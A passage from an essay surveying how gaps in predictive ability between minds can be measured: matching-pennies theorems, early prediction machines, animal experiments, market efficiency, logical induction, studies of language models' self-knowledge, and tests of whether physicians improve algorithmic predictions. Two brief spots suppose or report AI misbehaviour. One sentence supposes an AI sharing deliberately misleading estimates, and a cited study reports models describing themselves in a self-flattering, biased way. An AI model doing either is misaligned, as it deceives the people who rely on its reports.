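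Makarov also proved that no much smaller machine could do the job. An evader can repeat a fixed sequence of length k, and the predictor needs a separate loop of at least k states for each such sequence, counting rotations of a sequence as one and leaving out repetitions of anything shorter. For k = 20 there are 52,377 such sequences, so the predictor needs at least 1,047,540 states. The true minimum is higher, because evaders that repeat shorter sequences need loops of their own. Makarov's construction is much larger, with up to about 18 trillion states when k = 20. The polynomial factor stops mattering only for very large k.

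Beating the same 20-state evader can take 20 states if the predictor knows the evader's complete design, 400 if it knows everything but the starting state, and more than a million if it knows only the evader's size. A predictor's success is therefore poor evidence that it has more capacity than its opponent, unless we know what it already knew about that opponent.

### A fresh coin in every round

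The evader in Ben-Porath's proof flips its coins before the match and then has to reuse them. If it could flip a new coin in every round, it would win half its rounds without any memory, even against a superintelligence, because no amount of memory would help the predictor.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, proved that an evader that can't flip a coin for every round loses in proportion to the missing flips. With 80 flips for a match of 100 rounds, it will win at most 40 rounds on average against an opponent that knows its strategy and has unlimited computing power. The opponent lists every way the 80 flips could have fallen and works out what the evader would show next in each case. It predicts the move that appears in the most cases, and after each round it rules out the cases that the evader's actual move contradicts.

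That list would start with 2⁸⁰ entries, or about 10²⁴. There may be no faster method. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a few coin flips into a long sequence that no efficient program can tell from real flips. Budinich and Fortnow showed that if such generators exist, an evader with relatively few flips can be almost perfectly safe from opponents whose computing time is limited. Their existence depends on the unproved cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they don't exist, the number of flips has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) extends this result from matching pennies to all repeated games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. More computing power can therefore help against pseudorandom play, but not against fresh coin flips.

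An evader who flips a coin wins only half its rounds, even against an opponent who always shows heads. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, observe that a player can easily avoid losing but may struggle to take every chance to win, because recognising when an opponent isn't random can be arbitrarily hard. An even score is therefore weak evidence that two players are equally capable, since one of them may have been flipping a coin.

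### Machines that beat people

People are surprisingly bad at choosing randomly without a coin. In 1937, an American radio series invited listeners to receive a sequence of symbols by telepathy. The psychologist Louis Goodfellow noticed that the listeners' guesses weren't random, even though the sequences were. Poundstone, in *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior*, reports that when Goodfellow then asked people to make up five coin tosses, 78% started with heads. The radio listeners guessed heads, heads, tails, heads, tails (or its equivalent with other symbols) almost thirty times as often as five of the less popular symbol in a row.

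In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a machine that exploited such habits. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both worked. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether it had changed sides between them. For each situation, it kept a running count, from −3 to +3, of whether staying or changing would have won. If it had won the last two times it was in that situation, it followed the count. If it had won only one of those times, it followed the count three times out of four on average, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

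*Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds. This is only 53.3%, but random guessing would win that many rounds less than once in a billion attempts.

Shannon's machine was simpler and used about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as its memory. It tracked the same eight situations from the human's point of view. One situation in Shannon's 1953 memo is that the player "wins, plays the same, and wins" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953*, 2023). If the player had reacted the same way the last two times a situation arose, the machine bet on that reaction again. Otherwise it chose at random.

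The researchers connected the two machines and let them play several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues recreated both in software and ran ten matches of 200 rounds. Shannon's design won all ten, averaging 56% of rounds. By a rough count, Shannon's machine could store 19 bits about the play so far and Hagelbarger's about 41, so the machine with less memory predicted better. Hagelbarger credited the "agility" of Shannon's machine. It needed only two observations to change its prediction, while the count in Hagelbarger's could take several rounds to reverse.

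More memory did help a program that Breazu and colleagues wrote. It searches the whole history of play for the longest earlier pattern that matches the latest rounds, and it beat both of the old designs, averaging 56% or 57% over 200 rounds.

Tian and colleagues tried to model how people reason about their opponent. A player at the lowest level expects the opponent to repeat the last move. A player one level up expects the opponent to reason this way and responds accordingly, and so on. Because there are only two sides to show, the fifth level leads to the same choice as the first, so their program needs to consider only four. It estimates how likely the person is to move between levels after a win or a loss, and updates the estimates after every round. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

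These results are consistent with Ben-Porath's theorem. A human brain can hold far more than 19 bits, and the theorem shows that an evader with a large memory can be hard to exploit if it chooses its strategy well, but it doesn't guarantee that real players will choose well. Being out-predicted in matching pennies is therefore weak evidence about general ability, since Shannon's machine could predict people better than chance and couldn't do anything else.

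### Monkeys and rats against a predictor

Animals have also played against computers that tried to predict their choices. In *Prefrontal cortex and decision making in a mixed-strategy game*, Barraclough, Conroy and Lee (2004) had rhesus monkeys choose between two targets by looking at one of them. A monkey got juice if the computer had chosen the same target. When the computer chose at random, the monkeys mostly picked a favourite target, which didn't reduce their rewards because any strategy would be rewarded half the time.

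The researchers then had the computer look for patterns in a monkey's past choices and pick the target the monkey was less likely to choose. The monkeys began to use both targets about equally, but still tended to repeat a choice that had earned juice and to switch after one that hadn't. This program couldn't detect that habit because it ignored rewards. When a stronger program also used past rewards, the habit weakened and the monkeys' choices became closer to random. They still earned juice on close to half of the trials.

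Rats seem to change their approach more sharply. Tervo and colleagues had rats play a similar game against programs of different strengths (*Behavioral variability through stochastic choice and its gating by anterior cingulate cortex*, 2014). The rats outguessed weaker programs by using past outcomes to anticipate what the program would predict. When a program was too strong for this, they switched to choosing without regard to past outcomes. Choosing at random earns half the rewards on average, however good the opponent is.

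In both experiments, a stronger predictor made the animals less predictable. This makes it harder to measure the gap between two minds by prediction. Someone who recorded a rat's choices against a weak program would find patterns in them, and could wrongly conclude that a better program would win most of its rounds.

### From pennies to rich domains

The theorems of Ben-Porath and of Neyman and Spencer apply to every repeated two-player game with a finite set of moves and opposed interests. Chess fits this description if a complete plan for a whole game counts as a single move. But Ben-Porath's theorem guarantees the weaker player the result of optimal play in a single game. In matching pennies that is an even chance, which anyone can secure by flipping a coin. In chess it is the result of perfect play, and no human or program knows how to play perfectly. A domain is rich precisely because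 its players can't play optimally, as the guarantee requires.

Playing randomly doesn't protect a player in such a domain. A novice who chooses her chess moves by rolling dice will be very hard to predict, but she will lose even faster than usual. A chess engine can beat her without predicting her next move, because it can find moves that are good against every reply. Tian and colleagues draw a similar contrast between matching pennies, where success depends on recognising the opponent's habits, and games such as chess, Go and poker, where finding a winning strategy takes intensive calculation.

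The exponential growth in the memory needed for prediction may not carry over either. It arises because the evader can follow any sequence, including one with no pattern. A player in a rich domain has reasons for most of her moves, and a predictor who understands those reasons doesn't need to store every possible sequence. This is presumably why Maia-3 can predict 57% of human chess moves when there are usually more than 30 to choose from. But if the predictor can't understand the reasons, extra memory may not help at all, and the theorems don't cover that case.

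The results apply best to the parts of a rich domain that resemble matching pennies, where a player gains by being unpredictable and the options are about equally good. Bluffing in poker is an example. If a player bluffs at random and in the right proportion, even a far stronger opponent can't gain by trying to predict her bluffs, though she may still lose by misjudging the value of her cards.

Playing at random protects a player only as long as the opponent keeps to the rules. *What writing a failed rock paper scissors program taught me* (2025) describes a rock-paper-scissors programming contest with a separate bracket for programs that tried to cheat. One of the winners split itself into several copies, had each submit a different move, and shut down the copies that lost. Choosing perfectly at random would not have improved its opponents' chances.

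## Epistemic efficiency and its model in financial markets

### Errors without a predictable direction

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, in a domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors there. A weaker mind that cannot predict a stronger one's choices might still find mistakes in the stronger mind's beliefs, for example by noticing that its estimates are usually too high. The stronger mind would then not be epistemically efficient relative to the weaker one.

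Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives the example of a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It would not know the exact number, so its estimate would be wrong. But you should not expect to know in advance that the estimate will be 10% too high. The superintelligence could also use any reasoning that led you to that conclusion, and lower its estimate accordingly.

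Efficiency is different from accuracy. Suppose one agent's estimates for a thousand stars are each wrong by 30%, half too high and half too low, and you can't tell which are which. A second agent's estimates are all exactly 1% too high. The second agent is far more accurate, but only the first is efficient relative to you, because you can improve the second's estimates by dividing each by 1.01.

We can write the condition as an equation. Let x be the true value, a the agent's estimate, and c any correction you can compute from what you know, including the estimate itself. The agent is efficient relative to you if, for every such c,

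E[(x − a) · c] = 0,

where E is the average over the questions in the domain. This means that no correction you can compute tracks the agent's errors. If you add c to the estimate, the average squared error becomes

E[(x − a − c)²] = E[(x − a)²] − 2E[(x − a) · c] + E[c²].

For an efficient agent the middle term is zero, so your correction can only make the estimate worse. If the middle term is nonzero for some correction c, adding a suitable multiple of c improves the estimate.

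The average here is taken over actual outcomes, so confidence that you have found a bias is not enough. The condition also concerns average error, not the most likely direction of error. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $500,000. If an agent values it at 50 cents, that valuation will be too high 999,999 times in a million, and you can predict this. But you would gain nothing on average by selling tickets at that price, because the rare winning ticket would cost you what you had earned on the others. Arbital similarly warns that people who make steady money by selling options may be "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller".

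An agent doesn't have to be clever to be efficient relative to someone who knows very little. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is efficient relative to a person who knows only that average, but inefficient relative to anyone who looks at the sky. If two forecasters can see each other's numbers and the numbers differ, they can't both be efficient relative to each other, because the average outcome in such cases would have to equal both numbers.

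### Prices as estimates

The price of a heavily traded share is the closest familiar thing to an efficient agent. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably make money by using that information to predict them. Arbital applies this to short periods, arguing that anyone who claims a repeatable method of predicting 10% changes in the share prices of large American companies over a month is almost certainly mistaken. Prices may be badly wrong, and sharp corrections happen, but people can't reliably predict which way they will go.

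Economists define a market's efficiency relative to a set of information. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2009) summarises Eugene Fama's traditional classification, which has three forms. A market is weakly efficient if past prices don't help to predict future ones, semi-strongly efficient if no public information helps, and strongly efficient if even private information doesn't. In 1978 the economist Michael Jensen defined a market as efficient with respect to some information if nobody can make an economic profit by trading on it.

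Bias disappears from prices because traders can profit from finding it. If shares tend to rise after three days of gains, traders who notice will buy earlier, and their buying removes the pattern. Maymin cites research showing that such patterns tend to weaken substantially after publication. But some bias has to remain as a reward for looking. As the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued, gathering information costs money, and nobody would have a reason to pay for it if prices already contained all of it.

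Prices are also an imperfect example of unbiased estimates. Investors expect a higher return for holding a risky share, so its price may rise on average without anyone having made a mistake. To test whether a market is efficient, economists therefore have to assume a model of normal returns, a difficulty that Fama called the joint hypothesis problem. An AI's estimate of next week's rainfall avoids this problem because we can compare the estimate with the actual rainfall.

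The classification by information leaves out how well traders use their information, which matters most for comparing minds. An executive who knows about a secret takeover can beat the market without being more intelligent than other traders. To isolate a difference in ability, we would give two traders the same information and see whether one can make better use of it.

### A trader's memory

*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines efficiency relative to a trader's resources, such as time or memory. In its model, a trader with memory m sees only the last m returns (the daily changes in price) and uses them to decide whether to bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out. The trader gains one point for a correct bet and loses one for a wrong bet. A market is efficient for memory m if no rule that uses only the last m returns makes a profit on average.

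Suppose that three coin flips determine the first three returns, each +1 or −1. The fourth return is the product of the three, and then the market starts again with three new flips. A trader with a memory of two days has only the second and third returns to go on when it bets on the fourth:

| Second return | Third return | Fourth, if the first was +1 | Fourth, if the first was −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
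| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The trader has forgotten the first return, so in every row the fourth is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The other returns are new coin flips. Therefore, no rule with a two-day memory can make a profit, and this trader cannot distinguish the market from pure chance.

A trader with a three-day memory can multiply the last three returns and bet on the result. It always wins on the fourth day of the cycle and wins half the time on the other three days, so it wins 62.5% of its bets without knowing which day of the cycle it is. A trader with a much longer memory could work out the day by checking which returns have always been the product of the three before them, and then bet only on the days when it is sure to win.

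The same construction works for any memory. If m + 1 coin flips come before each product, the market is efficient for a memory of m but not for a memory of m + 1. However much memory a trader has, some market will look random to it but be profitable for a trader who remembers one day more, so the hierarchy of efficiency has no top level. A market made only of coin flips, however, is efficient for every memory, so nobody can exploit its prices.

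Efficiency is a limited measure of the size of a gap because a market is either efficient for a trader or not, and a single extra day of memory can change the answer. The profit from that extra day may be tiny. With 101 coin flips before each product, a trader with just enough memory wins only about 50.5% of its bets.

A trader may also have enough memory to use a rule but be unable to find it. When returns are always +1 or −1, there are 81 possible rules with a two-day memory, 6,561 with a three-day memory, and nearly two quadrillion with a five-day memory. Checking whether a given strategy would have made money is quick, but the number of strategies grows exponentially with the length of the price history. Maymin concludes from this that markets can be efficient only if P = NP, meaning that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Nobody knows whether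 P = NP. The conclusion depends on calling a market inefficient even when nobody can find the pattern it contains. If efficiency is defined relative to traders' resources, that market is efficient for everyone who trades in it, and this definition is more useful for comparing minds.

Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, extends the idea from the amount of memory to the type of machine. Computer scientists rank machines by the kinds of pattern they can recognise, with the finite automata from matching pennies at the bottom. Weinberger shows that a message that looks random to a machine at one level can be intelligible to one at a higher level. Whether a market looks efficient therefore depends on the participant's computing power.

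Removing the biases that one trader can see may create new ones. In the model of Hasanhodzic and colleagues, a correct bet moves the return one unit towards zero, and an incorrect bet moves it one unit further away. Suppose the returns repeat −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. A trader with a two-day memory sees −1 followed by 1 three times in each cycle, and the next return is negative twice, so its best rule is to bet on a fall after that pattern. The rule fails the third time. After the trader acts, the six returns it predicts correctly become 0, and the one it gets wrong grows from 2 to 3. Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that in some markets a trader with a long memory earns more after a trader with a short memory has acted than it could have before. An agent that corrects every bias it can detect might likewise leave larger ones for a stronger agent to find.

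### Prices for mathematical claims

Traders in the parity market are uncertain because of a memory limit they know about, but people are often uncertain because they haven't finished thinking. You could find out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 by computing it, without making any new observation. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty. It requires a claim to be at least as probable as any claim that implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would have to be equally certain of everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

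Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) tackled this problem with an imaginary market in *Logical Induction*. Each day, a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. Traders may buy and sell at these prices. A slow process publishes theorems one after another, and the reasoner tries to price sentences accurately long before their proofs appear.

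A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A value for its shares counts as possible until the published theorems rule it out. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof is published, the trader may lose everything it has paid. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, with no further risk.

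The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. A trader runs in polynomial time if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm combines the strategies of a growing number of traders. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined orders would gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

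This single requirement implies many properties of good reasoning. If no fast method can predict distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7. If it kept pricing these claims at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share for each new digit, pay out $1 about one time in ten, and gain 5 cents a share on average. For the same reason, if a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the inductor learns to assign them high probabilities even when their proofs are extremely long.

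Logical induction is a version of epistemic efficiency in which the weaker minds are all the polynomial-time traders. It too belongs to a hierarchy, because the class of traders can be changed. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a follow-up paper, notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that allowing only faster traders would give "dumber" inductors that need less computation.

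The guarantee rules out only unlimited gains, so a trader could make a million dollars from a logical inductor and then never profit again. At any given date, the prices may still have biases that a simple program could detect. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Garrabrant and colleagues show that even an ideal reasoner can't be efficient about everything. One of their examples is a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and the price is too low, but if the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and the price is too high. Anyone who can see the price therefore knows which way it is wrong. They avoid this problem by requiring each trader's orders to vary smoothly with the price, so that no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly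 50 cents.

### Would a superintelligence have to be efficient?

A reader commenting on Arbital's entry offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task.

1. A superintelligence would correct any bias that it knew it had.
2. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at every cognitive task, including the task of predicting its own remaining errors.
3. If a human could predict one of its errors, the superintelligence could therefore predict it too.
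4. It would already have corrected that error, so no human can predict its errors.

The third step doesn't follow if "better" means better overall. Suppose an AI's estimates contain 100 biases, and the AI can find 95 of them while a human can find three. The AI is much better at finding biases, but the human can still improve on its estimates if one of the three is a bias the AI misses.

The argument works if we also assume that the AI can find every bias that any human can find. Arbital comes close to assuming this when it treats any thought process we could use as accessible to the superintelligence. But this assumption and the first premise together practically define epistemic efficiency. The proof shows what follows from a strict definition of superintelligence, but it gives little reason to think that an actual machine, however capable, would meet that definition.

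Markets and logical inductors suggest a better argument, because neither depends on accurate self-knowledge. A market price improves when an outsider sees a bias and trades on it. A logical inductor runs the traders' strategies and adjusts its prices to what they would do. An AI with enough computing power could do the same without special insight into its own mind. It could imitate how people would correct its estimates, or ask them, and then adopt the corrections that had worked in the past.

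This argument is strongest where an AI gets many similar questions and quickly learns the answers, as with weather or short-term share prices. It is much weaker for questions like whether a new treaty will prevent a war, because there may be no record that shows whose corrections to trust. The argument also cannot help with the sentence about its own price. A superintelligence that had to publish its estimate would be predictably wrong about that sentence, and real forecasts can be wrong in a similar way when people react to them.

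The premise that an AI corrects every bias it knows about may not hold. Finding and removing a bias takes computing time, so an AI might sensibly leave a small one alone. It might also have a reason to mislead, in which case its private estimates could be efficient while the estimates it shares are biased in a direction people can guess.

### How well language models know their own errors

Experiments on present-day language models can show whether self-knowledge comes automatically with ability, though they can't settle what a superintelligence would do. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a test of whether a model has special knowledge of its own mistakes. The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict which questions each of them had answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Neither had an advantage in predicting its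 own results. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged even Llama's answers better than Llama did.

If general strength matters more than self-knowledge in predicting a mind's errors, a superintelligence should predict its own errors better than humans can, because it predicts most things better. But another AI of the same strength might predict those errors just as well, and might find some that the superintelligence missed. The superintelligence could then be efficient relative to humans but not relative to its peers.

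*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to pressure from a user, and compared the predictions with what the models did. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own description did. The most advanced models showed no detectable difference in this pattern. The self-descriptions were also biased in the models' favour, which is a direct failure of epistemic efficiency because a person who knows about the bias can predict which way such a model's account of itself is likely to be wrong.

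*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives evidence that models have some self-knowledge. Models explained their own behaviour, and other models used the explanations to try to predict it. A model's own explanations were more useful than those written by models from other families, even stronger ones. The results are compatible, because a model might be able to explain something about why it gave an answer and still be poor at estimating its general tendencies, such as how often it will misbehave.

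A model may also contain information about its errors that its self-assessments don't reflect. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a simple classifier to detect a model's wrong answers from its internal state. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored only 0.74. On those questions, an outsider could find the model's errors better by inspecting its internal state than by asking it.

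It is therefore unclear what it means for an AI to "know" that it is biased. Agolli gives an invented example in which acting on self-criticism does harm. A reviewer has warned an agent about 1,000 of its conclusions, of which 900 are badly reasoned and 100 are sound. An internal signal that is not available to the agent's self-assessment leads the agent to keep 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the bad ones. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it rejects 101 of the conclusions the agent kept, and 57 of those are sound. If each sound conclusion kept counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, following the self-assessment lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37.

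Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system works this way. The example shows that an agent's self-criticism can be reliable in general and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would change what the agent does. An AI that corrected every bias it believed it had could end up with worse estimates, and an observer who knew its record could improve on them by ignoring some of its corrections.

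### Whether efficiency is needed

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that corporations are not superintelligences, partly because they are not efficient, even though the share prices of large companies are. A company may persist for years in a mistake that investors can see. The investors can sell their shares, which corrects the price, but they have no comparable way to profit from correcting the company.

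A commenter on the efficiency entry objected that efficiency is little help in judging danger. Few arguments about superintelligence depend on an AI being better than people in every way. An AI that is better in only some ways may already be hard to control, and the safety problem and the economic value of AI do not change in kind when people lose their last advantage. The commenter wrote that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena "but not a necessary condition for almost anything". Assuming that an AI is efficient may even make the safety problem look easier, because such an AI would not misunderstand people in ways they could foresee.

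In his reply, Yudkowsky concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. He defends the idea as something to expect from enough cognitive power, and cites market prices and game-playing programs as precedents. The idea also gives a quick answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will believe something for a bad reason, since if they can see that the reason is bad, the AI presumably can too.

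He adds that an AI that is not efficient in any domain is irrelevant, since it could not even play superhuman chess. This goes too far, because on his own ladder of ability, chess programs could beat every human by 2006 but became efficient only around 2016. For about ten years they were superhuman, yet good players could still sometimes improve on their moves.

The objection is correct about necessity, and it matters for measuring gaps as well as for safety. A person who finds one predictable bias in an AI's estimates has shown that it is not efficient relative to her, but the AI may still be far ahead of her in almost everything else. The commenter allowed one exception, which is that efficiency marks the point where humans can no longer contribute anything useful. For forecasts, researchers can look for that point by testing whether adding human judgment makes a machine's predictions more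 accurate.

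## Tests of whether people can improve on machine predictions

A person who is less accurate than a machine may still be able to improve its predictions. Suppose a model and a doctor each predict which of 400 patients are ill. The model is right about 300 easy cases. Of the other 100 patients, 40 are ill, but the model gives each of them the same 40% chance of illness, so it classifies them all as healthy and is right about 60. The doctor is right about 240 of the easy cases and 70 of the hard ones. In total, the model is right 360 times and the doctor 310. Using the doctor's predictions for the hard cases and the model's for the rest gives 370 correct answers.

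### Grouping cases that look the same to a machine

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turned this idea into a general test, which has four steps.

1. Choose a class of models, such as eight programs that read X-rays, or all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Sort the cases into groups so that, within each group, no model in the class makes predictions that track the outcome.
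3. Check whether the expert's judgment tracks the outcome within any group.
4. Where it does, use the expert's judgment to adjust the prediction.

Let X be the information the models receive and Y the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. A group S is indistinguishable to the class if every model f in it satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The patients in a group may differ in many ways, as long as no model in the class can use the differences to predict who is ill.

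If the class contains only a few models, researchers can group the cases that receive the same predictions. For an infinite class, they use an algorithm that keeps improving a predictor until no model in the class can substantially reduce its error within any band of predictions. Each band then forms a group, such as the patients the predictor rates at 20% to 30% risk.

The expert has something to add if her judgment Ŷ has a nonzero covariance with the outcome within a group. Suppose the doctor calls 50 of the 100 hard cases ill and is right about 30 of them. Ten of the other 50 are also ill. The covariance is the share of patients who are ill and whom she calls ill, minus the share expected if her judgment were unrelated to the outcome:

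Cov(Y, Ŷ) = 0.30 − (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.10.

Without the doctor's judgment, the best available prediction gives every patient in the group a 40% chance of being ill, and its average squared error is 0.24. With her judgment, the prediction can be 60% for the patients she calls ill and 20% for the rest, which lowers the error to 0.20. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that the reduction is at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus an allowance of 2α. In this example, 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² is 0.04, which equals the reduction. The guarantee holds against every model in the class, including models nobody has built.

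The test is closely related to the equation for epistemic efficiency. Within a group, the models' best estimate is roughly the average outcome, so the error on each patient is the difference between that patient's outcome and the average. A nonzero covariance means that the doctor's judgment is correlated with this error, so the models are not efficient relative to the doctor.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

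An earlier version of the test used pairs of identical cases instead of larger groups. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians had decided which patients to admit, and the paper compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which converts nine facts about a patient, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a risk score from 0 to 23.

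By the study's definition, a patient needed admission if she required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met this definition.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
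| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians made many more errors than the most accurate rule, but they were not trying to minimise the number of errors. Sending home someone with dangerous bleeding is much worse than admitting someone unnecessarily, and the most accurate rule would send home 27% of the patients who needed to stay.

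To test whether the physicians knew anything that the score missed, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine facts, then examined what would happen if the two patients in each pair swapped decisions. If the physicians had used only those facts, swaps would remove errors about as often as they added them. Among 1,000 identical pairs, swaps would have added errors in 42 and removed them in only 2. In the other pairs, a swap would have made no difference because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a lopsided result.

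No algorithm can distinguish two patients if its inputs for them are the same, so the physicians apparently used information that the score lacks. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The test assumes that a physician's decision doesn't affect the outcome, but admission might make urgent treatment more likely. A separate specialist typically decided on that treatment, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

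People can know something a model doesn't and still improve its predictions only slightly. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted the patients into seven groups that no decision tree with up to three levels of questions could usefully divide further. Physicians' decisions were still correlated with outcomes within these groups. But on 724 patients set aside for testing, using the decisions lowered the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which could be due to chance.

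The groups can also show where to ask for a physician's judgment. One policy in the follow-up would use physicians' judgment for only one group and make the same decision for everyone within each of the other groups, automating 86% of decisions. It would admit 53.6% of the patients who didn't need admission, compared with the 77.0% that physicians had admitted. It would also admit 97.4% of the patients who did need it, which is short of the 99% that clinical guidelines expect an automated rule to catch at minimum.

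### Side information and better reasoning

A physician who has examined a patient has side information that a nine-item score lacks. The 2023 study includes a simple model of how this can make a poor predictor useful. The outcome is X + U plus random noise. The machine is given the exact value of X but not U. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and so makes worse use of X than the machine does. The machine may be far more accurate overall, but the expert's crude impression of U can still improve the machine's estimate.

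The emergency-room study therefore doesn't show that physicians reason better than an algorithm. Alur, Raghavan and Shah came closer to testing reasoning alone in a study of chest X-rays, because their radiologists saw only the images. They compared how three radiologists and eight leading programs from a public competition judged whether 500 X-rays showed atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The programs had been trained on 224,316 other X-rays.

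Overall, the radiologists and the programs performed about equally well. But all eight programs found atelectasis in 148 images (29.6%), and the radiologists recognised that some of these patients were healthy.

The radiologists' judgments carried extra information about nearly 30% of the patients, but replacing the programs' answers with theirs would have brought little or no gain in accuracy. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis. One radiologist correctly ruled it out in 18 of the 42 patients without it but missed it in 17 of the 106 who had it. Using this radiologist's answers instead of the programs' would have raised the number of correct answers from 106 to 107. Another radiologist also got 107 right, and the third got 97.

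That information is more useful for estimating probabilities. About 79% of the patients whom the first radiologist called ill had atelectasis, compared with 49% of those called healthy. The programs had given the same answer for all of them. But each program may have been more confident about some of these patients than others, which a yes-or-no answer would hide. The majority vote of five other radiologists also served as the correct diagnosis, so any habits that radiologists share would make them look more accurate.

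Improvements in AI will affect the two results differently. A program that reads X-rays better might distinguish among the 148 patients and leave the radiologists nothing to add. The emergency patients are identical on the nine facts the model has, so even a more intelligent model would need more facts to tell them apart. Language models can now read a physician's notes or question a patient directly, which gives them some of what used to be side information.

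In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues separately varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't do so consistently.

### Teams of people and AI

If a person can add something to a machine's predictions, the two together might outperform either alone, an outcome called synergy. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the teams performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. Teams tended to outperform their better member when it was the person and underperform when it was the AI. They also tended to underperform on decision tasks,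 and their results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating content.

Later trials with doctors gave mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. A 2025 trial by many of the same researchers tested 92 physicians on decisions about patient care. GPT-4 clearly helped them this time, but physicians using it did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Written cases give the AI and the doctor the same facts, which removes the doctor's advantage of having examined the patient. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these trials probably understate what AI can now do without a doctor.

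A person and an AI working together can do worse than the AI alone even when the person has something to add. In these experiments, the person usually sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision, so she can override it when it is right. The indistinguishability test instead uses past outcomes to determine when her judgment should get any weight. Combined this way, the same two sets of judgments could do better than the AI alone.

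### Professional forecasters against bots

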